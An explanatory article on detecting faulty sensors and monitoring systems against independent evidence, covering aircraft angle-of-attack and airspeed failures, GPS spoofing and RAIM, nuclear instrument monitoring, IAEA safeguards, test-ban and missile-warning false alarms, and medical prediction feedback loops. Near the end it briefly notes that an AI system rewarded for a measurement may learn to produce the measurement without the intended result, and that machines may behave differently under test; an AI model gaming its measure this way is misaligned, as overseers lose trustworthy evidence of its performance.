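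At that point the autopilot disconnects with an alarm, the crossbars that show the pilots where to steer disappear, and the flight controls change from *normal law* to *alternate law*. In normal law, the computers prevent the pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall. Alternate law replaces this protection with an audible stall warning, as Aero Corner's *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* explains. The three speed displays may all differ, with nothing to indicate which is right. The pilots can work out the speed from a handbook, because an aircraft with a given weight, nose angle and engine thrust flies at a predictable speed.

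### One vane at a time on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two vanes, one on each side of the nose, but a new function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) used only one at a time. If that vane showed too large an angle, MCAS automatically pushed the nose down. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS had acted on erroneous readings from a single sensor, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). Five months later, a similar malfunction caused a MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

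The independent source was the vane on the other side of the aircraft. An alert was supposed to appear when the two vanes disagreed, but AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that Boeing had not correctly enabled it. The Lion Air crew knew something was wrong and told air traffic control about problems with altitude and airspeed. But they had no indication that a vane was the cause, and Boeing's manuals did not mention MCAS. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that without the alert, flight crews could not report the miscalibrated vane. The same fault had affected the aircraft's previous flight, so a report might have led mechanics to it in time.

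In Ethiopia, the faulty vane set off the stick-shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots therefore received a clear but false warning. Thomas (2023), in *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*, reports that the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, criticized the crew's response.

Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both vanes before it acts. Like the flap controls on the A310, MCAS can switch off when the two readings disagree, because an aircraft can fly safely without it.

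A fault can also go unnoticed because nobody compares the recorded readings. FlightGlobal describes a BEA investigation of a Boeing 737 delivered new to the airline Transavia in 2015. Over three years, its right-hand vane had moved in "increasingly longer steps" relative to the left-hand one. The evidence was in the flight recordings throughout, but the BEA examined it only after the aircraft had produced alerts.

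### Ice in all the speed probes

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, which were all of the same type. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the flight control system rejected the air data, as its designers intended. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had already begun to address the probes' known weakness, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had not made replacement compulsory.

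On an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet, a blocked probe can lower the displayed airspeed from 272 to 97 knots. It also lowers the displayed altitude by about 300 feet, because the computers use the speed measurement to correct the altitude. If two probes ice up in the same way, their wrong readings can agree, and the computers can then reject a correct one. The A330 therefore also checks for sudden drops in speed. If the speed the computers are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the controls change to alternate law, because an airliner in normal flight cannot slow down that quickly.

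The pilots of flight 447 could have flown by the handbook values for nose angle and thrust, which do not depend on the probes. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) found that they did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with this procedure.

The aircraft's inertial units also kept working. They calculate movement from accelerations and rotations, without measuring the outside air. An A330 with a true airspeed of 461 knots and a 30-knot headwind moves over the ground at 431 knots. If ice lowers the airspeed reading to 182 knots, the computer calculates a tailwind of 249 knots to account for the difference. Wind cannot change that much in a few seconds, so this result would be strong evidence that the airspeed reading is wrong. But the calculation is meant to find the wind, so a crew dealing with several alarms would have to notice the strange result and interpret it.

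The vanes provided a third source of evidence. They measured the angle of attack well enough to trigger the stall warning, although the cockpit did not display the angle. According to FlightGlobal, the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds as the aircraft climbed with its nose high. When the measured airspeed then dropped below 60 knots, the computers treated the vane readings as invalid and the warning stopped, even though the stall had worsened. It sounded another eight times in the next 75 seconds as the speed fluctuated. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could raise the speed above 60 knots and bring the warning back, and the pilots could easily have taken its return as a sign that they had made a mistake.

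### Two frozen vanes that agreed

In November 2008, workers near Perpignan in southern France rinsed an Airbus A320 without covering its three angle-of-attack vanes, and water entered the housings of two of them. On a flight three days later, the water froze and held those two vanes at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are normal values for cruising. Albright (2016), a pilot who reproduces the BEA's findings, notes that the monitoring system gave no warning because the vanes had stopped almost simultaneously and at nearly the same angle. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), the BEA investigators' account, describes a later test in which a high-pressure jet pushed enough water into a vane's housing to block the vane once the water froze.

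The airline was returning the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the flight was meant to check its systems. One check was to slow down until the stall protection took effect. The cockpit display showed the speed at which this should happen, but the computers calculated that speed from the current airspeed and the measured angle of attack. Because the measured angle was frozen, the calculated speed was always the same fraction of the current speed. As the aircraft slowed, the displayed speed fell too, so the pilots could never reach it.

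The working vane triggered a stall warning at 99 knots. The captain responded correctly at first by adding thrust and lowering the nose. But while the aircraft was slowing, the automatic trim had moved part of the tail to its full nose-up position, and he did not move it back. He lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

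Two other sources could have alerted the crew earlier. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. Their results differed, so a small screen displayed "CHECK GW" (gross weight), but nobody noticed it. The crew also had a list of the correct minimum speed for each weight. The captain asked for the speeds, but the Air New Zealand pilot did not read them out. The aircraft slowed through 107 knots, its minimum speed, seven seconds before the stall warning.

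The low-speed check was a proof test of the stall protection, and it revealed the fault. Airbus's manual specifies about 14,000 feet for this check, according to the findings in Albright's account. The crew did it at about 3,000 feet, which left little room to recover.

#### When the computers reject the right vane

In a similar incident in 2014, the computers rejected the one vane that was working. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, describes how two vanes froze at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees as an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board climbed out of Bilbao, Spain. An aircraft stalls at a smaller angle as it gets closer to the speed of sound, so the limit at which the protection takes effect also falls. When that limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees, the computers were using an angle 0.3 degrees above it. The co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, and the protection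 immediately lowered the nose. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, until the captain pulled his stick fully back.

The computers on the A321 reject a vane if its reading is too far from the average of all three. Suppose two vanes are stuck at *a* and the third correctly shows *b*. The average is (2*a* + *b*)/3, which is 2|*a* − *b*|/3 from the correct reading but only |*a* − *b*|/3 from the stuck ones, so the correct vane always reaches the limit first. Here the computers rejected it about a minute after the autopilot was off, and the cockpit displayed a fault message for vane 3.

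The aircraft had automatically sent all three readings to the airline's technicians on the ground. They first suggested switching off air data computer 3 if necessary. The crew tried this, but it made no difference. After reviewing the readings, the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew switched off computer 2, which put the controls into alternate law and removed the protection. The captain had been holding the stick back for almost an hour and no longer had to.

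A constant reading from a vane is suspicious in itself, because airflow over an aircraft is never perfectly steady. Airlines later searched old flight data for vanes that had stuck at one value, and gave the results to the BFU. Such a search can find two frozen vanes even if both show the same value. Five weeks after the incident, EASA ordered airlines to adopt an Airbus emergency procedure in which the crew switches off two of the three air data computers.

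### How a satellite receiver checks itself

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long signals from several satellites take to arrive and converts these times into distances. It uses the distances to calculate its three position coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four satellites are enough to find these four unknowns, but four distances will usually produce an answer even if one is wrong. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can check whether all the distances fit one position. With a sixth, it can identify a faulty satellite by leaving out each one in turn until the remaining distances fit one position. Engineers call this *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*, or RAIM.

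A simpler case has only two unknowns. Suppose an aircraft flies along a straight line at a known height, and all the satellites are directly above that line. Let *x* be how far the aircraft is ahead of its assumed position, and *b* the clock error, converted to metres. For each satellite, *y* is the measured distance minus the distance expected at the assumed position. It should satisfy

*y* = *b* − *cx*,

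where *c* is the cosine of the satellite's angle above the horizon, with a minus sign if the satellite is behind the aircraft. The table shows the values of *y* in metres when *x* is 100 and *b* is 50, and then with two kinds of false signal.

| Satellite | *c* | All correct | C is 60 m too long | Coordinated false signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 130 | 130 | 930 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
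| C | 0.8 | −30 | 30 | −830 |
| D | 0.4 | 10 | 10 | −390 |

If C is wrong and the receiver uses only A and C, it calculates that *x* is 62.5 metres. This is 37.5 metres off, but both distances fit perfectly. If it adds B, no position fits all three. The best compromise leaves *residuals*, the gaps between measured and fitted values, of 10, −20 and 10 metres. The receiver combines them into

*T* = Σ *r*² / σ²,

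where *r* is a residual and σ is the usual size of a measurement error. With σ at 5 metres, *T* is 600/25, or 24. Ordinary errors would push *T* above 10.8 only once in 1,000 tests, so the receiver raises an alarm.

The receiver still cannot tell which of the three satellites is at fault, because any two of them fit perfectly. Adding D lets it identify C as the faulty one, because *T* is 0 when C is left out and at least 24 when any other satellite is left out.

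The last column shows the distances measured when someone on the ground transmits false signals for all four satellites. These distances all fit a position 1,100 metres ahead of the assumed one and a kilometre from the aircraft's true position, so *T* is 0. The test relies on satellites rarely going wrong together, but one transmitter that imitates them all can make every signal wrong at once. Adding more satellites does not help if the transmitter imitates those too.

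This kind of deception is called *spoofing*, and it can cause a silent failure. *Jamming* instead drowns out the real signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position and the crew can see that it has failed.

### Interference and what remains without GPS

Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025. It recorded 848 in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). Across a much larger area, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found a slight rise, from 56.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2024 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 rate was about twice the 2021 rate of 28.1.

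Pilots do not report most spoofing incidents. EASA counted about 6,000 in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The same article quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. According to slides from a workshop of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, pilots reported between 2.6 and 8.1 per cent of incidents in the six months to May (ICAO, 2026). This would mean 12 to 38 incidents for each report, a smaller gap than in the other estimate.

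EASA says aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation, though with less resilience. They can use inertial navigation, whose errors grow gradually, and radio beacons on the ground. Air traffic controllers can also locate them by radar, which matters because a controller who relied only on the position that many aircraft broadcast would see the same false position as the crew. In November 2026, interference affected about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands for some twenty minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that seven aircraft bound for Schiphol airport had problems but landed safely using other systems.

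However, the ground equipment has to be in place. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia after interference prevented two aircraft from landing. It resumed them once the airport had installed equipment that works without GPS, according to Правда України's *Thousands of passenger flight signals jammed over war zones*. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is closing many of its older radio beacons but keeping a minimum network in case GPS fails.

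Backup systems are also less independent than they appear if they use GPS data. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports that false GPS signals can affect an aircraft's clocks and weather radar. They can also trigger the ground proximity system's warning to pull up when the aircraft is at a safe height. Some pilots silence the system, so it can't warn them if they later fly too low.

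The effects of spoofing can persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area. ICAO's workshop slides describe 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74 per cent were again broadcasting a position with good integrity once they had left the area, but about 10 per cent were still broadcasting the lowest integrity rating when they reached the Atlantic.

On 3 July 2026, EASA revised its safety bulletin on interference. The new version includes standard phrases for pilots and controllers (EASA, 2026). EASA and EUROCONTROL published the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) after 13 member states wrote to ask for immediate action.

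### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

To certify ordinary aircraft software, engineers write down what a program must do and trace each part of the code to a requirement. They cannot do this for a neural network, because training sets its millions of internal values and no single value corresponds to a requirement. Regulators and standards bodies are therefore writing separate rules for neural networks.

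EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which covers logging and human oversight but not monitoring after sale. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the public had three months to comment and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) still called NPA 2025-07 a proposal in a paper prepared for a September 2026 conference, so it was not yet binding.

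EASA's guidance for developers, the AI Concept Paper, is more specific about monitoring. The 2024 edition asks that systems check during use whether their inputs are within the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions they were designed for, and alert users when they are not. It also asks developers to plan which data to record and to use these data to reassess safety while the system is in service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not impose monitoring requirements. It distinguishes between models that stay fixed after training and models that continue to learn in use.

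The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have worked together on machine learning since 2019. Their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers how to develop machine learning systems and get them approved. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. An earlier EUROCAE schedule gave 31 December 2025 as the target for publication, but slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give June 2026. EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the target for a supporting document and for an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

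Checking that inputs are within the design range would catch some faults, such as a camera image that has gone black. It would not have caught the frozen vanes at Perpignan, because 4 degrees is a normal reading in cruise. It would also miss false GPS signals that shift an aircraft's position by a kilometre along its route. To detect such faults, the system would need a measurement that the fault has not affected, such as the weight calculated from the fuel burned, or an inertial position that GPS has not corrected.

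## How do nuclear operators and inspectors check their instruments?

A nuclear reactor has an automatic protection system that shuts it down if pressure, temperature or another quantity passes a fixed limit, called a *setpoint*. Many plants measure each quantity in four channels and shut down the reactor if any two pass the setpoint. Like two-out-of-three voting, this tolerates one faulty channel, and the fourth channel also lets technicians test one while the other three stay in service.

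Operators typically compare the channels once a shift, in a procedure called a *channel check*. If three gauges show 155 bar and the fourth shows 149, someone investigates the fourth. To find smaller errors, technicians *calibrate* the transmitter (the device that turns pressure into an electrical signal). They isolate it, apply a series of known pressures, and adjust it if its output is inaccurate. *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments* (Hashemian, 2006) gives the usual calibration interval as one fuel cycle, or 18 to 24 months.

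Most instruments need no correction when they are calibrated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2006 *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* reports that less than 5 per cent do. The NRC's 2021 *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* cites a figure of about 10 per cent for transmitters. A technician can also put a sound transmitter out of adjustment while calibrating it. And if a transmitter starts to drift just after its calibration, it may stay wrong for two years.

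### Comparing sensors while the reactor runs

*Online monitoring* is a way to calibrate only the transmitters that need it. A computer collects readings from all the transmitters that measure the same quantity, averages them, and flags any transmitter whose reading is too far from the average. Technicians calibrate the flagged ones at the next shutdown.

If the true pressure is 155 bar and one of four transmitters has drifted upwards by 1.2 bar, the average reading is 155.3 bar, so the faulty transmitter is only 0.9 bar from the average, three-quarters of its real error. Engineers choose each setpoint to allow for a certain amount of drift, and PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* recommends that the monitoring limit stay within that allowance. If the plant can tolerate 1 bar of drift, the computer should flag any transmitter more than 0.75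 bar from the average.

In 2001, the Sizewell B power station in England began a project to use online monitoring. At the first shutdown, engineers postponed calibration for 70 per cent of the eligible transmitters, and Hashemian reports that they could have done so for another 10 per cent. The station was still calibrating transmitters by hand, so engineers could compare the two methods, which agreed for 81.8 per cent of calibrations. In 17.7 per cent, online monitoring flagged a transmitter that manual calibration found to be sound, and in about 0.5 per cent it missed one that had drifted.

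The 0.5 per cent is a share of all calibrations, most of which involved transmitters that had not drifted. In 1,000 calibrations, it would mean five misses. If 100 of those transmitters had drifted, the method would have missed one in 20 of them, and if only 50 had, one in ten. AMS's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021) gives a failure rate of about 1 per cent for online monitoring and 5 per cent for manual calibration. AMS, which Hashemian runs, developed and sells the method. The 1 per cent figure evidently leaves out the unnecessary flags, which do little harm because each leads to a calibration that the plant would have done without online monitoring.

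Engineers have identified 35 ways in which the common types of transmitter can fail, and comparing averages can reveal 31 of them. The other four can slow the transmitter, for example by blocking the small holes through which fluid moves inside it. A slow transmitter reads correctly while the pressure is steady but lags when the pressure drops suddenly, which is when the protection system most depends on it. Ordinary calibration doesn't test for this either. Engineers can detect the slowness by recording the small, continual fluctuations in pressure and comparing how quickly each transmitter follows them.

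A reactor also usually operates near one pressure, so its readings provide little evidence of a transmitter's accuracy at the much lower pressure that should trigger a shutdown. Data from startup and shutdown provide some of the missing evidence. If they don't provide enough, the NRC expects the plant to keep calibrating that transmitter on a fixed schedule.

### When the sensors drift together

If all four transmitters read 1 bar too high, so does their average, and the computer flags none of them. The NRC's 2006 review accepts that comparing redundant sensors cannot reveal such a fault while the plant is running. Periodic calibration cannot reveal it then either, so the review argues that nothing is lost. But a technician with an accurate pressure standard would find the error in all four at the next shutdown, and online monitoring removes most of those checks.

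The NRC asked AMS about this problem in 2021. AMS replied that studies of calibration records showed transmitters drifting in random directions, and that Sizewell B had found no common drift over many fuel cycles. The NRC accepted the evidence but also wanted a *backstop*, a maximum time within which technicians must calibrate at least one transmitter in each group. The limit is shorter for groups at greater risk of drifting together. According to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), Sizewell B already calibrates one transmitter from each redundant set as well as any that are flagged. With four transmitters in a set and an 18-month cycle, each one may go six years between calibrations, but one in the set is checked against an outside reference at least every 18 months. If that transmitter is 1 bar off and still agrees with the other three, the check shows that they are wrong too.

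Measurements of a different quantity can provide a check between shutdowns. In the most common type of reactor, a tank of boiling water called the pressurizer controls the pressure. Water boils at about 345°C at 155 bar and half a degree higher at 156 bar, so a thermometer in the tank could expose a 1 bar error shared by the pressure sensors, but only if it was accurate to within half a degree. Some programs, including neural networks, learn many such relationships from past data. According to the 2006 review, these programs can detect failures shared by several sensors during operation, but they need training data that contain no errors and cover the plant's later operating conditions. If a transmitter was already wrong during training, the program will treat its error as normal.

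The NRC first approved online monitoring in principle in 2000, with 14 conditions. Shumaker explains in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the industry found a few of these conditions too restrictive and expensive, and no US plant used the approval. The NRC completed its evaluation of AMS's version on 11 August 2021. Units 1 and 2 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to adopt it, and AMS has since reported permission for six reactors and applications for 11 more.

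### The valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut. About two hours and 22 minutes passed before anyone closed a second valve on the same pipe, and roughly half of the reactor core melted.

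Several other instruments showed signs of the leak. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water, and falling pressure in the reactor. But the relief valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the operators were used to a hot pipe. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main control panel, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

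One conflicting reading was the high water level in the pressurizer, which the operators had been trained to take as a sign that the reactor had plenty of water. In fact, steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the pressurizer. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself. The operators therefore reduced the emergency water supply when the reactor needed more.

The light was connected to the command, not to the valve, so it would have looked the same whether or not the valve closed. After the accident, the NRC required plants to install a direct indication of the valve's position, such as a switch that the valve moves or a flow sensor in the pipe behind it. Operators can also miss accurate lights. When the accident began, two closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and two lights correctly showed this. A maintenance tag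 covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

### Back-ups for digital systems

In a digital protection system, all four channels may run the same program and so share its mistakes. Since 1993, NRC policy has required designers to work out what a shared failure would do in each accident the plant must be able to withstand. If the failure would disable a safety function, the plant needs another means of protection that the same mistake is unlikely to affect. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the protection computers. In 2023 the NRC changed the policy to let designers use risk estimates when deciding how much diversity a plant needs.

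Sizewell B has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one built from magnetic circuits that run no software. US rules allow a back-up system to share more with the primary one. A 1984 regulation requires pressurized-water reactors to have separate equipment that starts the emergency water supply and stops the turbine if the normal shutdown system fails. This equipment has to differ from the shutdown system only "from sensor output" onwards, so both can use the same transmitters. If those transmitters drift together, both systems can get wrong readings.

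Digital systems can also test themselves continuously, which makes some routine tests look unnecessary. Southern Nuclear sought permission to reduce these tests at Vogtle's two newer reactors in its *Request for License Amendment Regarding Protection and Safety Monitoring System* (2019). A self-test can find a failed memory chip but not a setpoint that engineers specified incorrectly.

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, it covers how to manage an AI system according to its autonomy and the consequences if it fails. Under this approach, a program that suggests which pump to inspect would need less assurance than one that controls the pump. In a briefing at the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024), the regulators listed the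 use of existing safety and security engineering principles first among the paper's topics. They state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that any future rules will go through each regulator's usual process (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). The NRC's web page on its international work still refers readers to the paper for joint principles.

### Inspecting a state's nuclear material

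Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot assume that the people who keep a plant's records are honest. Most countries have agreed to declare their nuclear material to the agency, which checks that none of it has gone into weapons. According to an IAEA (2014) document on its methods, this work is based on accounting for the material and verifying those accounts on site.

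For each plant and period, the agency calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 180 and ends with 518 has 2 kilograms unaccounted for. This could be theft or measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", an amount that might be enough to make a bomb. In a large plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Enough plutonium for several bombs could therefore be missing from such a plant while its accounts still balance to within measurement error.

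An operator could also invent figures that balance perfectly. Inspectors therefore choose items at random from the operator's list and check them with their own instruments. A quick radiation measurement can show that a container is empty or holds the wrong material. Detecting that 2 per cent of the contents is missing takes accurate weighing and laboratory analysis, so inspectors do this for fewer items.

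In 1992 the IAEA's own measurements contradicted North Korea's declaration that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several separations in different years. North Korea had probably not expected the agency to be able to date the separations.

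Seals reduce how much inspectors have to measure. After inspectors measure and seal a container, an intact seal on their next visit shows that the old measurement is still good, provided nobody has copied the seal or cut through the container's wall. A summary by ANS lists 24,800 seals, 3,011 inspections and other on-site verifications, and 487 samples of nuclear material, apparently for a single year. Inspectors also took 481 environmental samples, such as surface wipes, which can pick up traces of material that a state has not declared.

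#### Sharing equipment with the operator

The IAEA sometimes shares scales, cameras or radiation detectors with the plant. An IAEA presentation lists lower costs and less radiation exposure for inspectors among the benefits, but warns that it may be hard to ensure the data are genuine. When the agency plans shared equipment, it assumes that the operator might try to falsify the data with the state's help.

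The usual protection against tampering is a digital signature. A processor uses a secret key, kept in a sealed box near the sensor, to calculate a code from each reading and its time. If the operator later changes the reading, the code no longer matches. The IAEA also requires that it approve and install every software update itself, since a new program could change readings before the processor signs them. Without such measures, the IAEA says, "I don't know" is the only valid answer when asked whether anybody has ever tampered with the equipment.

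A valid signature shows that the reading has not changed since it left the box, but not that the sensor was measuring the right thing. If an operator puts a photograph of a full storage room in front of a camera, the camera will produce correctly signed pictures of the photograph. The agency therefore also has to protect the sensor and its surroundings, and inspectors still visit to take their own measurements.

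### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but the organisation that would enforce it already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. They record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, and sound in the air too low-pitched for people to hear. The stations send these continuous recordings, called *waveforms*, to a data centre in Vienna.

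Software first looks for signals that stand out from the background at each station. It then searches for a place and time of origin that would fit the signals' arrival times at several stations. Unrelated signals can fit by chance, and the software then lists an earthquake or explosion that never happened. It produces three lists, the last about six hours after the recordings.

Human analysts start from the third list. Wang explains that they reject false events, correct the time or location of real ones, and add events that the software missed. In *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, Graham and Le Bras describe a review with several stages, in which one analyst goes through the automatic events, another scans the waveforms for missed events, and others check the results.

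Analysts have rejected about 43 per cent of the events on the third list in a typical year, and they added about 20 per cent of the events on their own list. These figures come from different periods, but together they imply that for every 100 automatic events, analysts keep about 57 and add about 14. The rejection rate was more than 58 per cent in the data for *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026).

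According to Ali and Alamneh, the analysts' full list, the Late Event Bulletin, contained 1,019,870 events for 2000 to 2024. Of these, 815,005 (80 per cent, or about 89 a day) also met the stricter criteria for the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which include detection by at least three of the network's primary stations.

The analysts' list misses many events even after careful review. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) compared several event lists for the western United States with a more detailed reference list. Nearly every event on the analysts' list was real, but the list included only 9 per cent of the reference events. Many of the events it missed were small, and the treaty network is meant to detect nuclear explosions rather than every quarry blast. An experimental program that worked directly from the waveforms found 33 per cent of the reference events, but only 14 per cent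 of the events it reported matched a reference event. Some of the rest may have been real events missing from the reference list.

#### What machine learning has changed

The standard software considers only the stations that detected a signal, but the stations that detected nothing can also help identify false events. If the software reports a large earthquake and a sensitive station nearby recorded only background noise, the event is probably false. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification* proposes scores that take such stations into account, and the 2026 study adds expert knowledge to help a program separate real events from false ones. The program learns from analysts' past decisions, so if they wrongly rejected a certain kind of event, it may learn to reject that kind too.

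The data centre has adopted a program called NET-VISA, which calculates how probable a set of events is, given the signals that each station did and did not detect. In tests on past data it missed significantly fewer events than the older software, and analysts now use it as one of their tools. It has not replaced the analysts, who were still scanning the waveforms in 2025. That year Ali and Alamneh described automatic processing as still prone to false and missed events.

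### Five missiles that did not exist

Officers have only minutes to review a missile warning. Early on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's control centre south of Moscow, judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radar showed nothing unusual.

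Radar could detect missiles only after they had risen above the horizon, several minutes after launch, so when Petrov had to decide, an empty radar screen was consistent with both a false alarm and a real attack. He could argue from the number of missiles immediately, but that argument depended on a guess about American plans. The five reported launches were also weaker evidence than they seemed. According to an article republished by the AI Incident Database, a single satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for missile launches. Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

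The United States seeks to confirm a missile warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice known as *dual phenomenology*. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engine, and ground radars detect radio waves that bounce off the missile. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from the satellites but not from the radar. In 1960 the rising moon caused an American early-warning radar to report a Soviet missile, an error a heat sensor would not have made. A missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and the radar may not detect it for the first ten minutes or more, so waiting for both sensors leaves less time to respond. Strictly requiring both to detect an attack would also block a correct warning if an attacker had disabled the radar.

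Using two kinds of sensor helps little if a fault arises after their data have been combined. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on the live screens of the North American air defence command and showed a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected any missiles.

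## What if the system affects the evidence used to check it?

When exercise data appeared on American warning screens in 1979, it did not affect the radars, so officers could learn the truth by calling the radar stations. That kind of check fails if the system has altered the evidence. A medical alert can prompt treatment that prevents the event it predicted, and a machine can work differently during a test. An AI system whose training rewards a good measurement may learn to produce that measurement without achieving the result it is meant to track.

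### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. Doctors treat all 100 early, which prevents three-quarters of the cases.

| Patients | Number | Would go into shock without early treatment | Actually go into shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 60 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 40 | 40 |
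| All | 1,000 | 100 | 55 |

The model is right about 60 of the 100 flagged patients, but someone who compares alerts with outcomes will see only 15 cases of shock among them and count the other 45 correct alerts as false. Suppose a broken data field then degrades the model until only 20 of the 100 patients it flags are at risk, and doctors have stopped acting on its alerts. All 20 go into shock, so the model's apparent accuracy rises from 15 to 20 per cent. The total number of cases also rises, from 55 to 100, but sicker patients could equally explain that increase.

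Researchers call this kind of feedback *performativity*. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that it can also make a model look better than it is. If doctors notice and treat 20 of the 40 patients the model missed, preventing 15 cases, the model will appear correct for 97.2 per cent of unflagged patients instead of 95.6 per cent.

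Checking the model only on untreated patients avoids outcomes that treatment has changed. But most of these patients have low scores, so their average outcome reveals little about how well the model works for high-risk patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead compare patients with similar scores. If the model is accurate, about 30 per cent of the untreated patients it gives a 30 per cent risk should go into shock. This comparison is sound if doctors choose whom to treat using only the score and other recorded information.

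It can also work if doctors use information that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose the rate of shock among untreated patients with a given score is always 5 points lower than the risk for all patients with that score. If the rate among untreated patients rises from 25 to 35 per cent, the risk for the whole group has also risen by 10 points. But in a simulation where doctors began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the model got worse, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30 per cent.

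Doctors who trust the model too much can also delay detection. When simulated doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent, few untreated high-risk patients remained, and a change that mainly affected that group took much longer to detect.

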